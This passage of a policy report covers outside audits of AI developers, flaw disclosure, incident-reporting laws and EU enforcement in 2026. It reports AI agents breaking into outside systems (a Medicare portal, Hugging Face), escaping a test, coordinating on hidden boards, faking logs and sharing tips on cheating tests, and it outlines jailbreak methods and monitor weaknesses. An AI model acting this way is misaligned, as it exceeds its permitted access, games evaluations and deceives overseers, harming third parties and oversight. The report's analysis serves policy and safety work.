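| Internal data and staff | Whether public claims match the company's records | Records that the company declines to hand over |
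| Internal systems that the outsider may attack | Whether a safety control works | Whether it still works after the company changes it |

Many of the published examples come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies also give it free access to their models, so it depends on their goodwill even when it takes no fee.

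A brief outside review of a model leaves the company with most of the control. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 to help judge how well the model could do AI research. But its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR wrote a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. A review like this might catch a surprising ability, but probably not a misleading choice of benchmarks.

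Outside reviewers can also check a company's safety claims by reading its private safety reports. The practice began with a trial, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

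METR has also tried to break OpenAI's controls. In a three-week exercise inside the company, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

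### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its most ambitious audit so far, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help build their successors, the company may advance faster than people can assess its risks. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the audit from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

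METR's access was unusually deep but limited. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It could therefore check Anthropic's claims against company records but not against the newest models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

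The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

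The evidence points to a real acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check how METR reached its overall judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

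Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Rivals would benefit from knowing which research methods had worked, so publishing them in a safety audit could speed up the AI race. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and it had commercial reasons to remove more than safety required. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that a redaction existed and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed in a table the important evidence it could not discuss. These terms are much better than letting the company edit the text. A further step would be to let a second body, such as UK AISI, read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed.

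The audit was most revealing where METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

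The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety framework includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but the company was applying its own threshold and described a borderline case in the way that suited it. An outsider with access to the private text could see how close the case was.

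Anthropic also kept some control over which questions METR could answer. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. That figure would have been hard to make look better than it was, and it would have interested anyone judging the company's promises.

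METR also had possible conflicts of interest. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. To its credit, it published the criticism anyway, but an audit system should not depend on auditors being willing to risk their access.

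### A first step, or companies marking their own work

"The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters after signing the Joint Commitment. "It is that this is a start." Pledges can be a useful start because companies can try different safety practices and drop those that don't work, which is harder once a law prescribes them. Voluntary action has also helped outsiders assess companies. Wang and colleagues could score the companies only because the companies had made commitments, and the Seoul commitments prompted several developers to publish their first safety frameworks. Anthropic also gave METR 11 weeks of access without a law requiring it.

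Trump gave a different reason for leaving the work to companies, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". METR's assessment is fairly good evidence against this claim. A very small team learned a good deal in less than three months, and its report was limited mostly by what the company permitted, not by the complexity of the models.

Critics object that the companies choose the promises and then judge whether they have kept them. Basu (2026) summed up part of the September deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to Duball, Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. "Only" is too strong, since OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in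 ChatGPT Agent within a day and without an order. But that repair required little sacrifice, and a pledge is harder to keep when doing so would make a company fall behind its competitors.

The companies' record on that test is discouraging, because they can also revise their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards had not kept up. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when competitors keep going. The same revision committed Anthropic to regular risk reports, which is a promise about disclosure rather than conduct.

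The "first step" argument also gets weaker each time someone uses it. The companies that signed in 2023 said they would follow their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress has passed no such law for frontier models, and the White House has presented another pledge as a beginning. The companies have made progress, moving from general promises about red-teaming to published frameworks and now to named deadlines, but nothing guarantees that the next pledge will be stricter. The Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted over two months this autumn, commit developers to "a human-centred approach", according to LaCasse. That commitment would be hard to assess with the yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues use.

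Pledges seem useful for getting information out of companies but weak at making them do anything expensive. The Joint Commitment could add to that information if the signatories give their auditors at least the terms METR had, which were control over the conclusions and the right to say what the company removed. It would add more if auditors could also choose which records to see and report when a company cancelled a check. METR needed 11 weeks to answer one main question about one company. At that pace, an auditor who started similar work on 31 December would be done in mid-March, about six weeks after the boards aim to finish reviewing their companies' compliance.

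## Disclosing flaws, fixing them and reporting incidents

Auditors see what a company agrees to show them, but weaknesses in AI systems are also found in other ways. Information about them is then shared in one of three ways. In flaw disclosure, whoever finds a weakness tells the developer first and others later. In voluntary sharing, developers warn one another or a government, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do under their 2025 agreement. In incident reporting, a developer formally notifies an authority of a defined harmful or dangerous event, usually because a law requires it.

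The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that people often confuse these routes and then build systems that do none of the jobs well. Sharing is continuous and depends on trust, while a report follows a particular event and goes only from the company to the authority. Neither repairs anything, and the Forum warns that requiring reports does not give officials the capacity to act on them. In 2026, when AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers, both the routes and the capacity to respond were often inadequate.

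### When the flaw is in a model

Software security settled on coordinated disclosure after years of argument. People who found flaws complained that companies ignored private warnings, while companies objected that early publication helped criminals. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the current convention, which is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a patch is ready sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users can install it before attackers learn what it fixed.

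The process gets harder when several companies' products share a flaw. In June 2017 Google researchers told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre, a weakness in the way most modern processors work. The companies kept it secret for seven months while they and operating system makers prepared fixes, but the news leaked days before the planned announcement. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the leak.

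Some model flaws fit this process well. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI in August, waited 90 days and published in November. Other flaws are harder to handle this way. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that small open models could be used to compute strings of odd-looking text that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. Each company could block the published strings, but anyone with the method could compute new ones.

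A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, so there is usually no line to correct. The developer can add a filter or train the model further, but either step may only make the failure rarer, and 90 days may pass without a full repair. If the model is open, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

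Some findings should also stay secret for much longer than 90 days. A prompt that makes a model give working instructions for growing a dangerous virus would help attackers as long as any model responded to it. But a researcher who promises never to publish gives up the main way to pressure a slow developer.

### Protecting the people who look for flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a process for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI. It defines a flaw broadly, as a condition that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harms. The definition covers both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and one that leaks passwords.

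Under their proposal, a student who found a jailbreak in Gemini would fill in a standard report with the model version, the steps to reproduce the failure, the policy it violated and the people it might hurt. Google would accept the report through a disclosure programme that covered all such flaws, not just conventional security bugs. If the jailbreak might also work on Claude or ChatGPT, a coordination centre would pass the report to Anthropic, OpenAI and other affected companies, such as those that build products on the models, so the student would not have to guess whom to tell or negotiate with each company separately.

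The proposal also includes a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who follow set rules will not face legal action or lose their accounts for their research. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and someone who tests a model for racial bias cannot be sure that it counts as security research.

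A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour has to depend on conduct. It might require testers to take no more data than necessary, report promptly and wait before publishing. A developer can also make promises only for itself. If OpenAI agrees not to sue, a tester could still be sued by Google, or by a hospital whose records the tester has opened. A researcher studying a jailbreak that works on five companies' models would need a promise from each, which is a good argument for common terms or a statute.

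Developers have become somewhat more open to outside reports of flaws. In 2023, OpenAI began paying outsiders to report security bugs, but it excluded jailbreaks. By 2025 it was offering $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards against biological misuse, but only to approved testers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Such a scheme produces useful reports and keeps dangerous details private, but it also lets the company decide whether the public learns of the flaw.

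### Project Glasswing

AI models now also find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 partners that build or maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview before any general release. The project began mainly as an arrangement between companies, but Anthropic said it would work with the United States and allied governments to expand it.

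After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often depend on volunteers. Mythos flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. By 22 May, outside security firms or Anthropic's own staff had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 of those had patches.

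Too few people are available to verify and repair the flaws. Serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers, already swamped by poor AI-generated bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day convention is harder to maintain because volunteers need more time when hundreds of reports arrive at once, but a long delay is more dangerous when an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw independently.

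In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust figures they could not check. Few patches were to be expected in May, since most of the 90-day periods had not ended, and publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. His complaint about trust is stronger, because about five months into the project the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's public ledger of findings with the claim that software maintainers had fixed 421 of them. The main list contained 82 entries with numbers from CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, while the separate CVE list had 70.

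The other fixes may still be real, because maintainers often repair a flaw without publishing a notice. VulnCheck also considers such AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws. But outsiders could not use the ledger to check the company's total, as they are supposed to be able to. Mozilla's figure is more convincing because Mozilla maintains Firefox and made the repairs itself.

### The government clearinghouse

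If several companies point similar models at the same code, its maintainers may receive the same bug report many times. The executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to address this by creating a clearinghouse. According to the Federal Register, the Treasury secretary had 30 days to form it, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to coordinate who scans which software, confirm reported flaws, and decide which to fix first.

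Suppose a bank and an AI company both find a flaw in a program that banks use to encrypt payments. The clearinghouse could merge the two reports, check the flaw once, and put it ahead of minor bugs in the maintainers' queue. It could also warn power companies that use the same program, which the bank and the AI company might not have thought to do.

In July the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The announcement gave no figures for flaws received or repaired, and in October the government refused a request to release its papers on the scheme. Glasswing has disclosed much more than Gold Eagle, though its accounts may be untidy.

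The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), from the security-research project disclose.io, criticized the order for setting out how officials should measure machine-found flaws but not how those flaws will reach defenders. The criticism is somewhat unfair, since the order makes the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating repairs. But that instruction is much vaguer than the rules of coordinated disclosure, which specify whom a finder should notify and when publication will follow.

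Clear rules are more important because the NSA is involved. The agency protects American networks, but it also uses secret software flaws to spy on foreign ones. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a leaked NSA tool, which exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had kept to itself. The White House's announcement contains no firm promise that the government will pass flaws on for repair, so companies may hesitate to send newly found ones to Gold Eagle.

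### When a developer must report an incident

Glasswing and Gold Eagle depend on cooperation, but some events now carry a legal duty to tell the authorities. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
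- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm (the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage)
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

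The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, uses the same four definitions but gives developers less time. The July 2025 version of the EU's Code of Practice covers a wider range of harms and sets a separate deadline for each.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Any of the four critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
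| SB 53, urgent cases | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Any of the same four incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE Act, urgent cases | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
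| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

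Illinois has also enacted a frontier law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. The American laws mostly avoid this problem. Developers report the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether they were using the model internally, and they can correct the report later. The EU Code also provides for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

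Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident in either state. The receiving office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### The Medicare breach

The first known case of its kind in Australia shows how much these rules leave out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia for Medicare,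 the country's public health insurance scheme.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and written a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after that internal record. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

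None of the duties in the table clearly applied:

- Under California's law, the event does not seem to match any of the four definitions. Nobody stole model weights, and there were no reports of death, injury or damage near $1 billion. The agent broke into another organisation's server, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. If the law had applied, a report would have been due by 27 August.
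- New York's law was not yet in force, and its definitions would have excluded the breach for the same reasons. Its 72-hour deadline would have fallen around 15 August.
- The EU Code comes closest, because it mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, with a deadline that would have fallen on 17 August. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, and exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The victim was also outside the EU. A duty to report is therefore doubtful, though OpenAI has signed the Code.

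Even a report filed on time might not have helped Australia. Under SB 53, the developer would have sent it to California's emergency office, which may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, and its ordinary 15-day rule does not require the developer to tell the victim. New York's office will have more freedom to share reports with other governments.

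Instead, OpenAI used the route for flaw disclosure, emailing an address where the public can report weaknesses in Services Australia's systems. The email described a "security vulnerability" that one of OpenAI's models had identified. It did say that the model had read files on the server, but an inbox for public tip-offs is a poor place for a company to report a breach by its own agent. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

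Australia's delay supports the Forum's point that officials need the capacity to respond as well as the right to a report. But OpenAI was responsible for far more of the lost time, taking up to 54 days to notice the breach. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, because it runs from when the developer discovers an incident. A company that rarely checks what its agents have done can comply with a 72-hour rule and still report an incident months after it happened. In late 2025 OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, that it had incident plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, but those plans could only help after someone had noticed the problem.

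### California's threshold

Like the Medicare case, an incident earlier in the summer fell outside California's law. OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. Some also faked parts of their activity logs.

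Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

That conclusion is debatable. Faking logs looks like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring, and the exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, whereas this one was designed to measure hacking. The state could reply that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but that is a judgement the developer makes first. If experts can disagree about an attack by 700 agents, a company's lawyers will often find grounds for not reporting.

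Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German wiki in May. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had turned the site into a message board where they shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI replied that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

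OpenAI was right that there was no industry standard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. But a company does not need a standard to tell a website's owner that the company's agents have taken over the site.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the state's rules should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). State Senator Scott Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener is hardly neutral about his own bill, but it would also have required outside audits, which SB 53 does not.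 METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI gave them access. The company limited them to 18 days of activity and asked them not to assess the quality of its response.

### Would reporting duties stop companies from sharing?

The Forum worries most that wider duties could damage voluntary sharing. It argues that a company will "rationally limit" what it shares if taking part in an exchange exposes it to reporting requirements. An engineer who would otherwise warn a rival about a strange result might first have to ask a lawyer whether the message would prove that the company knew of an incident. The Forum also expects broad definitions to bury serious reports under trivial ones. It would leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels.

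This fear is reasonable, since the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gave companies cause to be careful about what they tell officials. The worry about volume is also sound. A developer that reviews billions of agent runs will find many small oddities, too many for an emergency office to read a report on each.

But the voluntary system has not supplied the early warnings the Forum expects. Australia waited 83 days. The public learned of the German wiki from journalists, about four months after the hijacking. In both cases the information was embarrassing to the company that held it, and a voluntary channel gives companies little reason to report such information quickly. The Forum says its members' exchanges have led to concrete improvements in security. Even if they have, an exchange among six developers does not help a government agency or a website owner outside the group.

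The Forum's warning is most persuasive against a law under which sharing information triggers a duty to report. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer must report a critical safety incident involving its own models whether or not it has told anyone else, and a rival that hears about the incident has no duty to report it. Sharing can still create evidence of when a company knew about an incident, as any internal email can.

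American aviation has kept the two systems apart for decades. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally does not use them to punish people. Aircraft operators, however, must immediately report accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, to accident investigators. Pilots keep sending NASA their accounts because the promise of protection is clear and NASA is separate from the regulator. AI has no body that plays NASA's role, since the Forum belongs to the companies and the government's testers work for an administration that has shut models down.

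Lawmakers could also set the reporting trigger somewhere between catastrophe and every odd result. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, as summarised on the legal site Mondaq, covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. That might have covered the Medicare breach, but it could also have covered a great deal of harmless behaviour. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a developer's agent enters someone else's computer system without permission. Such events should be rare enough to investigate, and a company can usually confirm one without estimating the risk of catastrophe. The rule would do the most good if it also required the company to tell the system's owner.

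In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. New York may be able to move sooner, because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation from 1 January 2027 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*). A developer might, however, challenge a rule that went well beyond the four incidents the legislature chose.

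## National and state law: duties, thresholds and penalties

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report incidents, assess their models for serious risks and record what they do about those risks. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Penalties range from a $1 million fine in California to loss of access to the European market.

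### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to "providers", the companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, give information to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers have further duties if a model carries "systemic risk", which in practice means that it is about as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the dangers, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to:

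- test the model by up-to-date methods, including red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

Suppose Google realises while training a new Gemini model that it will cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Google has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission decides. Google must then carry out the four duties, and most large developers follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they have done so. Google can release the model without waiting for the Commission's reply. Most of the paperwork goes to the AI Office, so the public sees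 little of it.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

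The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. A company can be fined as much for obstruction as for a dangerous model. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The power to fine refusals strengthens the Commission's bargaining position. Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU only in June, after months of requests, when the Commission could not yet penalise a refusal.

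The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. The whistleblower channel may prove more useful, because employees can see things that a company leaves out of its documents.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the agents that broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026. The two cases are OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests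 for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

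The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and legal experts questioned in October whether the Act applied to them. But Bloomberg's sources argued that the break-ins could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The text gives the Commission some grounds to argue that the Act applies. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from developing a model. The preamble adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", although a preamble can only help interpret the articles and cannot override them. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial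 of a system for its intended purpose, and the attack was unplanned.

The Commission's case should be stronger if the agent ran on a model already on sale, since the exemption covers only work done before release. The Commission would find it much harder to apply the law to an unreleased research model. That is awkward, because developers run their newest models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

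Timing could also make enforcement harder, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. The Commission may find it easier to act on weaknesses that continued after 2 August, or on incomplete answers to its October questions.

American pressure gives the Commission a political reason to go slowly as well as a legal one. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A decision that the exemption covers these incidents would at least show lawmakers what to change, whereas quietly backing off would leave developers and the public unsure how the law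 applies.

### California: publication first

California's SB 53 has less ambitious aims. In their report on carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and hopes to use that evidence to write better rules later.

The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and must do considerably more. Their release reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic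 risk and the part outside evaluators played.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased weights. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

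SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about developers' internal use of their own models. The framework must cover the risks of that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of these risks, normally every three months. The public cannot see the summaries, and the law gives the office no power to check them by examining the models.

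The state attorney general enforces SB 53, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes, though a single episode might involve several violations. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a model above the threshold, publish nothing about it and face no fine under the law.

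Legislators accepted some of these weaknesses to get the bill passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they responded to opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The last change probably matters most now, because the definitions have not been updated as the technology has changed.

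### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the law close to California's.

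New York will require large developers to publish much the same documents as California does, so one set may largely satisfy both states. The main difference is New York's regulator, a new office in the department that already supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive incident reports, and the developers will help pay for it. It can write regulations on more than incident reporting, so it could make the other duties more demanding. The attorney general will bring cases for penalties.

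| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption) | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main public documents | Summary of training data | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model |
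| Power to inspect a model | Yes | No | No |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

AEI groups the Illinois law with these two, since it also deals with transparency and safety frameworks.

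### How the laws count compute

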